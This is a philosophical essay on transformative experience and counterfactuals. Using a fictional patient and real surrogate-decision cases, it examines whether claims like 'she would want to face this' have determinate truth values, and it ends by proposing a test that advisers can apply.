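# Transformative Ordeals and Whether There Is a Fact About What a Person Would Have Wanted

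## Transformative ordeals and the meanings of "she would want it"

A transformative experience teaches a person something they could not have learnt without it and also changes what they most care about. The Yale philosopher L. A. Paul coined the term, and her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* brought it into wide use. Her leading examples are choices people make about their own lives, above all whether to have a child. Others have since applied the idea in medicine, psychology and the study of religion. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists losing a loved one, going to war and facing a serious illness as examples, alongside parenthood and emigration.

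Parents, doctors, teachers and advisers sometimes leave a person to struggle, or put her through something painful, and defend this by saying that she would want to face it. Usually one can test such a claim against the person's preferences. But a transformative ordeal may change the very preferences by which she would judge whether it was worth facing. She then has one set of preferences before it and another after it, and if she never goes through it she may keep the first set or develop a third. One has to settle which of these preferences "she would want it" refers to before asking whether it is true.

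### Epistemic and personal transformation

The first chapter of the book, Paul's *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), starts with a fantasy in which you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it, they love it, and they tell you that no mere human could understand why. You cannot compare what the two lives are like to live, since you know only one of them. You also cannot rely much on what your friends say, because "their preferences are the ones vampires have, not the ones humans have".

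The new vampire changes in two separate ways. One is epistemic, or to do with knowledge. An experience is epistemically transformative if it is new to someone and teaches them what that kind of experience is like, which they could not have learned in any other way. They could not have learned it otherwise because of how human minds and languages work. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, compares this with trying to describe the colour of the sky to someone who has never seen colour. Once people have had the experience, they can also imagine and anticipate things that they could not before.

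Paul gives a modest example in a talk for the website Edge. A traveller in Thailand has to choose between pineapple and durian for breakfast, but has never eaten durian, a Southeast Asian fruit that some people call the king of fruits and others find repulsive. The first bite teaches the traveller what durian tastes like but otherwise leaves their life unchanged, so the experience is only epistemically transformative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* says the same is probably true of tasting Vegemite and seeing colour for the first time.

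The other change is personal. An experience is personally transformative if it changes you by "substantially revising your core preferences or revising how you experience being yourself", in the wording that Daoust (2021), in *Transformative Experiences, Rational Decisions and Shark Attacks*, quotes from the 2014 book. A core preference is one that much else in a person's life depends on. A commitment to a political cause may be one, unlike a taste for pineapple.

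Personal change without any epistemic change is harder to find in a pure form. A fairly good candidate is the British philosopher Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune when his rich relatives die. He foresees that he may then lose his ideals, so he tells his wife to think of him as having ceased to exist if he does. If he grew up among wealthy people, he would learn little about what wealth is like by inheriting it, and the change would be in what he stands for.

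Parenthood is Paul's standard example of both at once. She argues that people cannot know what attachment to their own child will be like until they have one, and that this attachment then reorders what they want. Only experiences that do both count as transformative in her strict sense. The same event can be transformative for one person and not for another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a critic objected that someone who has helped to bring up a much younger sibling already knows something of parenthood. Paul replied that for such a person the transformation may have come earlier.

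### Ullmann-Margalit on decisions that change the chooser

The idea that a decision can change the person who makes it is older than Paul's book. The Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit set it out in *Opting*, an essay for the 1984/85 yearbook of a research institute in Berlin. She compares decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice, with Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but needs replacing for the very small and the very large. The small decisions are between things one has no reason to rank, such as the identical boxes of corn flakes in an example on the Oxford University Press blog (2021). She calls the big ones opting.

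Opting has four features. The decision is likely to transform what the person believes and values. She can't reverse it, or can't do so in a way she could bear. She knows both of these things when she decides. And the option she turned down stays with her, and she may keep judging how her life has turned out against it.

On the ordinary theory, a choice is rational if it best serves the chooser's desires, given the chooser's beliefs. She thinks this theory breaks down here because opting changes both the desires and the beliefs, so what the person does afterwards has to be assessed by a new standard, a new "rationality base". The chooser cannot tell beforehand what the new base will be, and so has to decide from within "the prison of his present rationality base".

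Ullmann-Margalit (2006) returned to the subject in a note in *Big Decisions*, with the story of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they had theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring in the way he had feared, and was happy. Old Person, the man before he had the child, did not want New Person's preferences, but New Person has them and approves of having them. Ullmann-Margalit answers the question of whether he chose rightly with more questions: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?" The Oxford University Press blog describes the puzzle as whether the values that count are those a person holds when she decides or those her possible later selves will hold.

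*Opting* sets aside turning points that come from outside, such as an accident, a death in the family or a military draft. It also sets aside decisions that people make in an official role and that mainly affect others, such as a judge's sentence. These limits are fair for an essay on personal choice, but both exclude the case of someone who faces a hard recovery from an injury while an adviser decides whether to help her.

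### Suffering that nobody chose

Paul's definition has no such limits. She remarks in passing that people do not choose or deliberate about all of their transformative experiences, and her 2014 book mentions violent attacks, major surgery and the death of a child. But she writes mostly about choice. Havi Carel, a philosopher at Bristol who works on illness, and her co-author Ian James Kidd think this emphasis is out of proportion to the role choice plays in life. In *Suffering as Transformative Experience* (2019), they sort transformative experiences into three kinds.

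Paul usually discusses voluntary experiences, which a person chooses to have. An involuntary experience is the unintended result of something the person did choose. In their example, someone pulls a child out of the path of a car, is hit, and never walks again. The rescuer chose to save the child but would not have chosen the disability. A non-voluntary experience involves no choice at all. Their example is Primo Levi, the Italian writer whom the Nazis sent to Auschwitz after his arrest at 24. He learned there what starvation and degradation are, and the experience changed who he was. An experience can also begin as one kind and end as another, as when a couple choose to have a child and lose the pregnancy.

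There is a good case that an injury or illness meets the epistemic half of the definition. Carel (2025), in *Suffering, critical illness, and radical bodily doubt*, describes how healthy people take it for granted that their legs will carry them, while an ill person who has lost that confidence has to plan a trip to the grocer's like an expedition. Everyday health gives little idea of this. On the personal half, Carel writes that serious illness brings a complete revision of "what one considers desirable, acceptable, liveable". Carel and Kidd (2020), in *Expanding transformative experience*, argue that many transformations build up gradually over long periods. This fits a slow recovery, in which the patient may want the same things from one day to the next, much better than the example of the vampire's bite does.

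Some transformative ordeals raise no puzzle. A shark attack would change most people's core preferences, but anyone can rationally refuse to swim with hungry sharks without knowing what an attack is like. Daoust proposes that this is because transformation poses a problem for rational choice only when the outcome can satisfy some of the person's new core preferences and frustrate others. A shark attack only frustrates them. A long recovery may be different if the patient comes out of it with new commitments and a life in which she can live up to them.

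Carel and Kidd argue that people should reduce suffering where they can, and should not seek it out or endure it unnecessarily for what it teaches. They also insist that suffering often brings no growth. Trauma can leave lasting damage and distrust, and some trauma destroys a person's ability to make sense of what happened. They claim only that certain kinds of suffering can bring certain goods to certain people, given the right material and social conditions. Paul similarly allows that hardship can have value even when nobody would choose it if an easier path were available. She thereby separates the value of an ordeal from whether anyone wants to face it.

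### The case of Ines

Ines, a fictional patient, faces a hard two-year recovery from an injury. An adviser can give her a treatment that would spare her those years, and she asks for it. By stipulation, she will be glad of whichever happens. If she goes through the recovery, she will prize what she learnt to care about in those years and would not give them back. If she gets the treatment, she will think of the two years as a misery she was lucky to miss.

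No real adviser could be sure of this much, but the case stipulates it because the puzzle would remain. Someone who knew exactly how Ines would feel on either path would still have to work out whether she "would want" the hard one.

Her injury is non-voluntary in Carel and Kidd's sense. The two years would be voluntary if Ines turned the treatment down, but they are non-voluntary for her if the adviser withholds it, even though somebody chose them. Carel and Kidd sort ordeals by what the sufferer did, so an ordeal that another person could have prevented belongs in the same class as an earthquake. But they also remark that when something forces an experience on a person, the forcing is part of what is bad about it. Ines may therefore have views about the adviser's conduct as well as about the two years.

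Both cautions also apply to the adviser. The first is a reason not to withhold the treatment in order to improve her, and the second is a reason not to assume that a real patient would come out of it as Ines does.

### Five readings of the claim

Suppose the adviser withholds the treatment and says, "She would want to face this." On the plainest reading, this claim is about what she wants now, before the ordeal, and it is false because she has asked for the treatment. Not everyone thinks that a stated preference settles the matter. In Cowart and Burt's *Confronting Death* (1998), a published dialogue between a burn survivor and a Yale law professor, Robert Burt calls it unsatisfactory for a doctor merely to ask a patient "What do you want?" and carry out the reply.

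Pressed on this, the adviser will probably appeal to Ines's informed preference, meaning what she would prefer beforehand if she fully knew what the two years are like and what life without them is like. The adviser will say that Ines asks for the treatment only because she does not know what she would be missing. Many people who say "she would want it" against someone's spoken wishes must have something like this in mind. Nothing stipulated about Ines settles what her informed preference would be. There may be no fact about it, since giving her full knowledge of both lives might itself change what she prefers, and different ways of informing her might change it differently.

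The claim that she would want the ordeal could also be about her later preferences, which depend on what happens to her. If she goes through the ordeal, she would endorse it afterward, and the claim is true. If she has the treatment, she would be glad to have missed the ordeal, and the claim is false. Being glad afterward that things went as they did is retrospective endorsement, which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein appeal to when they approve of interventions that leave people better off "as judged by themselves".

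A claim about what Ines would later prefer must specify when. Carel and Kidd follow the philosopher Michael Brady in defining suffering as an unpleasant experience together with a desire that it not be occurring. By that definition, Ines will want the experience to stop for as long as she suffers. She may still want the treatment, just as a runner may want the pain in her legs to end and still want to finish the race. But an adviser who asked Ines in the worst month might well get a different answer from one who asked after she had recovered, and the stipulation covers only her answer after recovery.

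That leaves her attitude to the withholding itself. Ines could be glad of the two years and still resent the adviser for refusing her. Dax Cowart, the burn survivor of the dialogue, had a similar response. A propane explosion in 1973 burned more than two-thirds of his body, and for over a year his doctors kept treating him while he begged them to let him die. According to a newspaper report in Queensborough Community College's *Rights, Truth and Consent*, at 48 he was free of pain and glad to be alive, but still held that the doctors had had no right to keep him alive against his wishes. "The price in terms of pain was much too high," he said.

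The parallel with Ines is loose. Cowart's doctors imposed the ordeal by treating him, while her adviser would impose it by not treating her, and her life is not at stake. Cowart also did more than resent his doctors, since he still wished they had let him die. But his report shows that a person can be glad to be alive without that gladness extending to the ordeal or to the people who put him through it. Ines, by stipulation, would be glad of the ordeal, but it does not follow that she would forgive the adviser.

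The two attitudes can also differ in the other direction. A smoker who has asked a friend to hide his cigarettes may beg for one while wanting the friend to refuse. If Ines were like that, she would be asking for the treatment while hoping not to get it.

| What "she would want to face this" may mean | The answer for Ines |
|---|---|
| Her earlier preference, before the ordeal | No: she asks for the treatment |
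| Her informed preference, if she fully knew both lives beforehand | Open, and perhaps there is no answer |
| Her preference after the ordeal | Yes: she would be glad of it |
| Her preference after being spared | No: she would be glad to have missed it |
| Her attitude to the adviser's withholding the treatment | Open: it follows from none of the other four |

### An answer nobody knows, and no answer

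Two rows of the table are open, for different reasons. Some questions have a true answer that nobody knows. A sealed jar of coins holds an odd or even number of them, whether or not anyone counts them. Other questions are indeterminate, which means that they have no true answer. For example, Shakespeare does not say how many steps lead up to the battlements in *Hamlet*, and no real staircase could settle it.

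The durian breakfast raises a question of each sort. The first is whether the traveller will like durian. Presumably there is an answer, which depends on the traveller's palate, and one bite would reveal it. The second is whether the traveller, before that bite, already prefers the taste of one fruit to the taste of the other. In the Edge talk Paul says that in a certain sense the value of tasting durian is "not defined" for someone who has never tried it, and that the traveller cannot really have a preference based on taste. This is a stronger claim than that the traveller doesn't know the value, and it is open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, who imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, but nobody can describe it. Anyone who knows this has reason to look, so a person can apparently put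 some value on an experience without knowing what it is like. If that is right, the traveller may need only enough reports from durian eaters to form a preference.

There can be a fact about something even if nobody could ever find it out. Nobody will ever learn how many leaves a particular oak had in the summer of 1850, but it had some number of them. Still, it is easy to confuse being unable to find something out with there being nothing to find out. Levi wrote "I do not and cannot know what I would be today" had he never been in the camp, which sounds like an admission of ignorance. Carel and Kidd quote him as adding that to say would be to describe "a future that never took place", which could mean that there was never anything to know.

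For Ines, the row about the withholding is open because the story doesn't give her view of the adviser, and since she is fictional, there is no further fact about it. A real patient in her place would usually have a view, or would form one when asked, so the adviser could learn it by asking her. But asking might not settle the informed preference. She might be unable to say what she would want if she fully knew both lives, and a complete record of her character and history might not contain the answer either.

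Ambiguity is a third, separate problem. Ines has a definite preference now and a definite one at the end of each path, but "she would want to face this" doesn't specify which of them it is about. So her being glad either way doesn't show that there is no fact about what she wants. An adviser can remove the ambiguity by saying which preference is meant.

If there is a fact about whether she would want the ordeal, an adviser who does not know it can look for evidence, estimate a probability, and turn out to be wrong. Without such a fact, "seventy per cent likely that she would want it" does not estimate anything, and more evidence will not improve it. An adviser who goes ahead on that basis has made the decision for her, and no fact about her preferences supports that decision.

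## Whether there is a fact about what an informed person would have wanted

An adviser's claim that Ines would want the two years if she fully knew both lives is what philosophers call a counterfactual. Despite the name, the "if" part of a counterfactual can be true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor says that if Jones had taken arsenic he would have exactly the symptoms he has now, and means this as evidence that Jones took it. In Ines's case the "if" part is false, because she does not know both lives. Nobody can observe what she wants when informed, so there has to be some other way of telling whether the claim is true.

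### The nearest situation

Most current work on this question goes back to two American philosophers, Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. Arregui (2025), in *Counterfactuals*, ranks their proposals as arguably the most important philosophical influences on linguists who study counterfactual sentences. Lewis's best-known example is "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over." This is true if kangaroos topple over in a situation where they have no tails and everything else stays as close to the actual world as that allows. Gravity still works there, and kangaroos still have the same heavy hindquarters. A situation in which tailless kangaroos have learnt to use walking sticks doesn't count, because it departs from the actual world more than it needs to. Philosophers call these imagined situations possible worlds, and describe them as nearer to the actual world or farther from it.

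On this account, adding a condition to a claim about what would happen can change whether the claim is true. A match would light if struck, but not if struck under water. Likewise, Ines might want the recovery if she knew about the friendships that patients form on a rehabilitation ward, but not if she also knew about the ninth month. So evidence about what Ines would want if she were partly informed doesn't settle what she would want if she were fully informed.

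Asking what Ines would want if she were merely better informed doesn't work either. Lewis asked how long a printed one-inch line would be if it were more than an inch long. For any length one picks, a slightly shorter line would be closer to the actual one, so there is no nearest situation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles*, Stalnaker replied that such tiny differences don't count in most conversations. He may be right, but the nearest situation in which Ines is better informed is one in which she has read another page of a leaflet, and the adviser obviously has a larger improvement in mind.

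### When two situations are equally near

Sometimes no single situation is nearest. The standard example, from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, concerns the French composer Georges Bizet and the Italian composer Giuseppe Verdi. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or would Verdi have been French? A situation in which both are Nigerian is less near, because it changes two nationalities where changing one is enough. But according to *What If Bizet and Verdi had Been Compatriots?*, there seems to be no good reason to call either the situation in which both are Italian or the one in which both are French nearer than the other.

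Lewis holds that a "would" claim is true only if it holds in all the nearest situations. Suppose Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots. "Bizet would have been Italian" fails where both are French, and "Verdi would have been French" fails where both are Italian, so both claims are false. We can say only that Bizet might have been Italian and that Verdi might have been French. Lewis admitted that it sounds like a contradiction to deny that Bizet would have been Italian and also deny that he would not have been.

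Stalnaker traces the trouble to nearness, which is vague in much the way "tall" is. We can sharpen it so that the Italian situation is nearer, or so that the French one is. A claim is true if it holds on every reasonable sharpening and false if it fails on every one. "Bizet would have been Italian" holds on some and fails on others, so it is neither true nor false. But it is true that one situation or the other would have happened, because one of them is nearer on every sharpening.

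Another option is that one of the two claims is true but nobody can find out which. Todd, Rabern and Schwarz discuss this option in *Illusions of Commutativity*, using the example of a hundred identical fair coins that nobody ever flips. If there is a fact about how each would have landed, then perhaps the first would have come up tails and the second heads. But nothing about the coins, or about anything else in the world, could explain the difference. Physics would be incomplete, since it doesn't cover how unflipped coins would have landed, and it is hard to see how anyone could learn such a fact even in principle. Stalnaker coined the word "counterfact" for whatever makes a counterfactual true, and these counterfacts would not depend on any other facts.

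One argument for such facts starts from how people talk about chance. Most speakers give a 50% probability to the claim that an unflipped fair coin would have landed heads, and 50% to the claim that it would have landed tails. The two claims can't both be true, so the probability that one of them is true is 100%. If Lewis is right, both claims are false and most speakers are wrong about the coin. The argument has force, but there is a simpler explanation. The 50% may just measure how often coins land heads when people flip them in such conditions, which requires no hidden fact about a particular coin.

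An adviser doesn't have to settle this dispute, because the adviser isn't in a position to assert "Ines would want the ordeal" on any of these views. If Ines's informed preference is a tie like Quine's, the claim is false on Lewis's view and neither true nor false on Stalnaker's. If there are hidden facts, the claim may be true, but an adviser who asserted it would be right only by luck.

Ordinary English makes ties easy to miss. When people hear that Sam doesn't want to leave, they infer that Sam wants to stay. Todd and colleagues point out that if this inference were always good, nobody could be indifferent about anything, and they think "would" misleads in the same way. Suppose an adviser works out, perhaps correctly, that it is not true that a fully informed Ines would want the treatment. In a tie, it doesn't follow that she would want to go without it, though that is a very natural conclusion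 to draw.

### Three ways to inform Ines

It is much less clear what it would take for Ines to know both lives fully than what it takes for two people to be compatriots. The argument below is a reconstruction that combines Paul's claim that some things can be learnt only by living through them with objections that the philosophers Connie Rosati and David Sobel raised in the 1990s to "full-information" accounts of a person's good. On these accounts, what is good for someone is roughly what she would want for herself if she knew, vividly and completely, what each of the lives open to her would be like. An adviser who appeals to Ines's informed preference relies on much the same idea, and so faces the same difficulties.

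Suppose Ines reads diaries by people who went through the recovery, talks at length to them and to people who had the treatment, and studies the medical evidence. There is probably a fact about what she would want afterward. But if Paul is right, she still wouldn't know what the two years are like, so she wouldn't be fully informed. Sobel similarly argued that reports can leave out exactly what would have moved the person who hears them. How much testimony can teach her is an open and partly empirical question. Still, an adviser who relies on it can't describe her as fully informed, and has to accept that she might read everything and still ask for the treatment.

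Suppose instead that she learns what the ordeal is like by going through it. By stipulation, she is then glad of it because she has come to care about new things. She therefore reports her later preference, but the adviser wanted to know what the woman who asked for the treatment would prefer.

Ines also has only half of the information, because she has not lived the life in which she was spared. Sobel considered a person who samples lives one after another, but each life would affect how the person saw the next. The easier life might seem thin to someone fresh from two years of recovery, though it would not seem thin to someone who had gone straight into it. Starting with the easier life might make the recovery seem worse. He also considered wiping the person's memory before each life and restoring all the memories at the end. This removes the effect of order, but Ines would then remember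 being devoted to two incompatible sets of things, and it is hard to see why that person's preference should count as hers. Rosati's criticism helps to explain the difficulty. How a person experiences a life depends on her character, so the traits that let her appreciate one life from the inside may prevent her from appreciating another.

The adviser will presumably want Ines to have the knowledge without the change. Imagine a drug that gives her, for one afternoon, something like complete memories of both lives and leaves her values unchanged.

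Such a drug may not be possible. If Paul is right about parents, knowing what it is like to be attached to one's child may require being attached to the child. Similarly, Ines might be unable to know what it is like to care so much about whatever she would come to prize in her recovery without actually caring about it. If the drug is impossible in that strong sense, the adviser's claim has a more technical problem. Philosophers often assume that all counterfactuals with an impossible "if" are trivially true. On that assumption, it is true that the informed Ines would want the recovery and also true that she would not.

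Even if we grant that such a drug is possible, we still need to say what it means for it to leave her values "exactly as they are." Suppose that Ines now cares most about her work, and that on the ward she would come to prize a slower life and her friendships with a few other patients. One way to keep her values fixed is to keep her current ranking of her concerns. On the drug, she then sees, and even feels, how much those friends would mean to her, but she still puts her work first, so she wants the treatment.

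Another way is to keep her character fixed, including how she responds to what happens to her. Say Ines gets attached to anyone she goes through something hard with. Then the memories of the ward will affect her much as the ward itself would have, and by the end of the afternoon she wants the recovery. Or one might keep her wishes about what to care about fixed. Perhaps she has often thought that work matters too much to her. Then she may choose the recovery because it would make work matter less to her, but not for the sake of the friendships.

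A defender of informed preferences will object that we keep Ines's values fixed only by keeping her ranking fixed, and that if we hold her character fixed instead, the drug has changed her values. This objection has some force. But people revise their rankings when they learn things, and that is much of the reason for informing them. Nobody, including Ines, has a ranking that no discovery could alter. If we keep her ranking but suspend her usual way of responding to new knowledge, we change her too, though less visibly.

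There are several situations in which Ines knows both lives and keeps her values, but what she wants differs among them. None seems closer to the actual Ines than the others. This is the same kind of tie as the one between the Italian and the French composers, and it affects the adviser's claim in the same way. Even a complete record of her life, which would show her ranking, her character and her wishes about herself, would leave open which of these to hold fixed.

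The argument depends on the illustration, which shows that nothing in the idea of full information rules out a tie, but it doesn't show that every person in Ines's place faces one.

### Patients who cannot be asked

Courts and doctors faced a version of this problem long before Paul wrote about transformative experience. When a patient can't decide, because of a coma or dementia for instance, a surrogate must. Under the standard of substituted judgment, the surrogate should make the decision the patient would have made if competent. The standard began in nineteenth-century English courts, which managed the property of people who had lost their reason. The law allowed a court to spend the money only for the owner's benefit, but relatives in need sometimes asked for a share that the owner would clearly have given them. Judges could grant these requests by asking what the owner would have wanted.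 American courts applied the idea to medical treatment in the 1970s.

Broström (2007), in *The Substituted Judgment Standard*, remarks that almost everyone who hears about the standard worries that nobody could know what the patient would have decided, but thinks there is a deeper problem. *What the patient would have decided* (2007), written with Mats Johansson and Morten Nielsen, sets it out. A surrogate has to imagine the patient as competent, but the usual wording of the standard doesn't specify how competent, what mood, beliefs and commitments the patient has, or the circumstances of the imagined decision. Different ways of filling these in can lead to different decisions.

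A surrogate might imagine the patient at his last moment of competence, but many people lose their abilities slowly and may by then have been deciding badly for some time. The surrogate might instead imagine the patient at the height of his powers, or choose the decision most characteristic of him over his life. The article gives the example of a patient who was mildly depressed for most of his life and characteristically did not want to make up his mind, so looking for his most characteristic decision would yield none. The surrogate might also imagine an idealised patient who is calm, clear-headed and well informed. That avoids the problem of depression, but such a patient never existed, and it is unclear how following his decision would respect the real patient's right to decide for himself.

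*A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* contains a fuller case. Phil, a retired philosopher, lived for his family and the life of the mind. Late in life he became so anxious that even small decisions frightened him. After a stroke he is permanently unconscious and on a respirator, and his daughter has to decide whether to stop it. When he was younger, Phil would probably have told her to stop it, but once he became anxious he would probably have found the decision too daunting, and the respirator would have stayed on. Even if his daughter knows him perfectly, she may have no answer about what he would have wanted.

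It follows that one can't simply test how well surrogates judge what a patient would have wanted. The usual studies ask people what treatment they would want in an imagined illness, then ask their relatives to guess the answers. In one review of such studies, surrogates were wrong in nearly a third of cases. But Broström argues that these studies compare the guess with the wrong thing. A healthy person who answers the questionnaire has an actual preference about a hypothetical situation, while the standard is about the preference she would have had in a hypothetical state of mind, which nobody can observe. Software that predicts patients' choices has the same problem. A questionnaire can still be good evidence wherever the versions of the patient agree, but where they disagree, no guess can be accurate until someone says which version counts.

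John Storar's case is more extreme. He was 52, had a mental age of about 18 months, and was dying of bladder cancer. Doctors kept him alive with blood transfusions, and his mother, who visited him almost every day, asked a court to stop them. The trial judge agreed, finding that Storar would have preferred this if he had been able to decide. A higher court compared the judge's question to asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?" Nagasawa argues in *Proxy Consent and Counterfactuals* that the trial judge had no basis for this finding. Storar had never been competent, so there were no earlier competent wishes to consult, and nobody can tell what the nearest situation with a competent Storar would be like. There might also be two equally near situations, one in which Storar agrees to end the transfusions and one in which he refuses.

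Nagasawa treats two different difficulties as one. Nobody can tell which situation is nearest, but that may be a matter of ignorance, whereas if two situations were tied for nearest, there would be no answer to know. He leaves open whether the difficulty is practical or goes deeper. He also notes that on Lewis's theory a tie would make the judge's claim false, which is a harsher result than making it indeterminate. Ines's case offers far more evidence than Storar's, since she has a lifetime of choices that anyone can study. But she made none of those choices knowing both of the lives in front of her.

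Primo Levi asked who he would be without the camp, and only part of that question has a factual answer. He had trained as a chemist before his arrest, so it is a fact that he would have been a trained chemist in any similar life without the camp. But nothing about the actual Levi settles what he would have cared about at sixty. He might have escaped arrest and gone on fighting with the partisans, or he might never have joined them, and the decades that followed could have shaped him in very different ways.

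### Repairing the "if"

Much of the trouble with substituted judgment looks technical, and philosophers have offered a technical repair that answers an objection by Edward Wierenga. The objection concerns Brother Fox, a priest of 83 who fell into a coma during a hernia operation in 1979. Fox had said that doctors may withdraw a respirator only from someone who is deeply unconscious and beyond hope. His friend Father Eichner asked a court to have the respirator removed, and the judge held that Fox would have agreed if competent. Wierenga objected that a competent Fox would be conscious, and so by his own principle would want to keep the respirator.

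In the case of Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a vegetative state, the court imagined her "miraculously lucid for an interval." Imagining the same of Fox doesn't help either, because a man who had just become lucid by a miracle might well beg his doctors to wait in case it happened again.

Deborah Barnbaum changes what the imagined patient decides about, and Nagasawa does so in a modified form. They ask what Fox, in the nearest situation in which he can consent, wants done for the Fox who is unconscious in the actual world. This doesn't require anyone to be conscious and unconscious at once, and the answer fits what Fox had said.

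The repair is useful for Ines, because her case contains a puzzle like Wierenga's. The two years offer her, among other things, knowledge of what they are like. A fully informed Ines already has that knowledge, so she has less reason than the real one to go through with the recovery. The repaired question is what the informed Ines would want for the Ines who has not yet learnt any of this. This is clearly a better question, but it doesn't break the tie, because an informed Ines with today's ranking and an informed Ines with today's character can still want different things for the actual patient.

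In *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making* (2009), Johansson and Broström reply to the repair. They grant that it may avoid the logical objection, but argue that its defenders have not understood why anyone should care what the patient would have decided. Broström answers that surrogates show respect by asking the question, because they recognise that the patient has a point of view and that their own has no special standing. On this view, a surrogate's honest mistake does not in itself morally harm the patient, and nobody needs to specify every detail of the imagined patient.

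This makes some sense at the bedside of an unconscious stranger, but it would be a bad excuse for Ines's adviser. If the point of asking what Ines would want is to respect her point of view, the adviser can ask her what it is, since she is awake.

### Asking which life she endorsed

A more promising reply appeals to what the patient valued, not to what she would have chosen. In *Clarifying substituted judgement*, Phillips and Wendler propose that surrogates choose whatever best promotes the life the patient valued for herself. What she valued is an ordinary fact about her past. Guessing what she would have decided is then just a rule of thumb, which usually works because people usually decide in line with what they value.

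Phillips and Wendler's best example is a patient who always avoided needles, is now unconscious, and needs antibiotics through a drip. She would have refused if awake. If she held a religious belief that injections violate something sacred, the surrogate has a strong reason to refuse for her. But if she was merely afraid of needles, thought the fear baseless and regretted that she could never get over it, refusing the drip would not respect her. In effect, the proposal uses what the real patient thought of her own preferences to choose among the many imagined patients. When someone's values have changed, Phillips and Wendler follow the most recent ones she held while competent.

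They also accept that there is often no correct answer. The life a person wants to lead seldom determines which of her five favourite restaurants to go to, and when she can no longer choose, working out which one she would have picked does her no good. Several treatments may fit her life equally well, and surrogates may be relieved to know that they are not looking for a single hidden answer.

To apply this to Ines, the adviser would have to look at what she has valued up to now. If she regards her fear of hard things as a weakness that has spoiled her plans before, her request might be like the refusal of the drip. If she values her work and wants to get back to it, the request is what one would expect from her. This is a fair question, and it is more likely to have an answer than the question about full knowledge. But the answer can't take into account what she would come to value on the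 ward, because she has never valued it.

Phillips and Wendler restrict the proposal to patients who can't decide, or who don't object to what the surrogate chooses, so it doesn't let anyone overrule a competent patient. They hold that the mere fact that a competent adult has made a choice is an important reason to respect it, even if the choice is unwise or doesn't fit the person's own values.

*A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* argues that the endorsed-life proposal also offers no guidance when a patient endorsed several things that now conflict. It proposes that the surrogate instead ask, "what would I decide if the patient's values were my own?" Phil's daughter imagines caring about family and the life of the mind as he did, uses her own judgment, and has the respirator stopped. This method produces a decision, but if Phil had two daughters who knew his values equally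 well, they might weigh them differently and reach opposite conclusions. The daughter's own judgment settles the conflict, which the article concedes by describing the decision as at best a joint one.

### Predicting what someone will like

Someone might object that this argument proves too much. People often make true claims about what others would have wanted. A woman who has watched her brother pick the olives out of every salad for thirty years knows that he would not have liked the olive tapenade, even though she hasn't specified whether he would have been hungry or eaten it on toast. If leaving such details open meant that there was no fact about what someone would have wanted, there would be no fact about whether he would have liked the tapenade, or about any similar case.

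The complaint is right about the brother, and it shows a limit of the argument. He dislikes the tapenade in nearly all the ways of filling in his encounter with it, and the exceptions, such as one where he has just finished a week's fast, are far-fetched. Tasting it doesn't change the palate he judges it with. The same is usually true of an entirely new taste, since a traveller who tries durian judges it with the palate they already had. An unfamiliar experience produces a tie only if it also changes what the person judges it with.

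Acquired tastes fall in between. A man who has never heard an opera might dislike his first evening but like opera after a year of going every month. Neither answer would be mysterious, but "he would like opera" is too loose to be true or false until someone says which time is meant. The same goes for many claims about hardship. A teacher who says that a pupil would enjoy a hard course may be wrong about the start of the school year but right about the end.

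### A test

These cases suggest a test that an adviser can use. The adviser lists the different ways the person could be informed and works out what she would want in each case. If the answers all agree, there is a fact about her informed preference, and the adviser may state it. Otherwise, there is no such fact that anyone could appeal to.

The test fits the theories of both Lewis and Stalnaker. Lewis requires a "would" claim to hold in all the nearest situations, and Stalnaker requires it to hold on all reasonable ways of judging nearness. Someone who believes in hidden facts can also use the test, since a fact that nobody could ever discover doesn't help Ines or her adviser.

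A situation belongs on the list only if it meets three conditions. Ines must know what both lives are like, as far as anyone can, which excludes a version of her who has only heard from enthusiasts. She must be in a state of mind that she would recognise as fit for deciding, which excludes panic and heavy sedation. Her values must be her actual ones or develop from them in a way that someone can describe. The adviser must also draw up the list before working out the answers, because otherwise it is tempting to remove whichever version gives an unwelcome answer.

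The table applies the test to Ines as described earlier, and to a variant in which the two years would be just as hard but would bring her nothing she came to value.

| What stays fixed while she learns what both lives are like | What Ines would want | What she would want in the changed case |
|---|---|---|
| The order in which she ranks her concerns today | The treatment | The treatment |
| Her character, including how she responds to events | The recovery | The treatment |
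| Her wish to care less about work | The recovery | The treatment |

In the changed case, there is a fact about what Ines would want, and the adviser can correctly say that she would want the treatment. Paul's point about knowledge still holds, since Ines can't know beforehand what the two years are like, but it doesn't undermine the adviser's claim. In the original case, the answers differ.

The rows of the table split two against one, but that does not amount to a probability of two in three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example, from the philosopher Malte Willer, in which such a figure does make sense. An urn holds 90 gold coins, which win, 10 silver ones, which lose, and a plastic one. If John were to draw a gold or silver coin, he would win, and this is 90% likely because of the proportions of coins in the urn. The rows of the table don't reflect any such proportions.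 Someone could change the figure by adding a fourth way to hold Ines's values fixed, or by splitting one row into two, without learning anything about her.

A percentage can be meaningful within a single row. If seven in ten people with her character and knowledge would choose the recovery, 70 percent is a reasonable estimate for that row, and more evidence would improve it.

The test can go wrong. Agreement among the versions on the list is weaker evidence if the list is short, and nobody can be sure of having thought of every version that matters. It is also often difficult to judge what each version would want. An adviser can always get a definite answer by asking about only one version. For example, "If she could see the ward and still put her work first, she would want the treatment" may be true. But the adviser then has to explain why that version of Ines should take priority over the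 others, and no further fact about what she would want can explain this.

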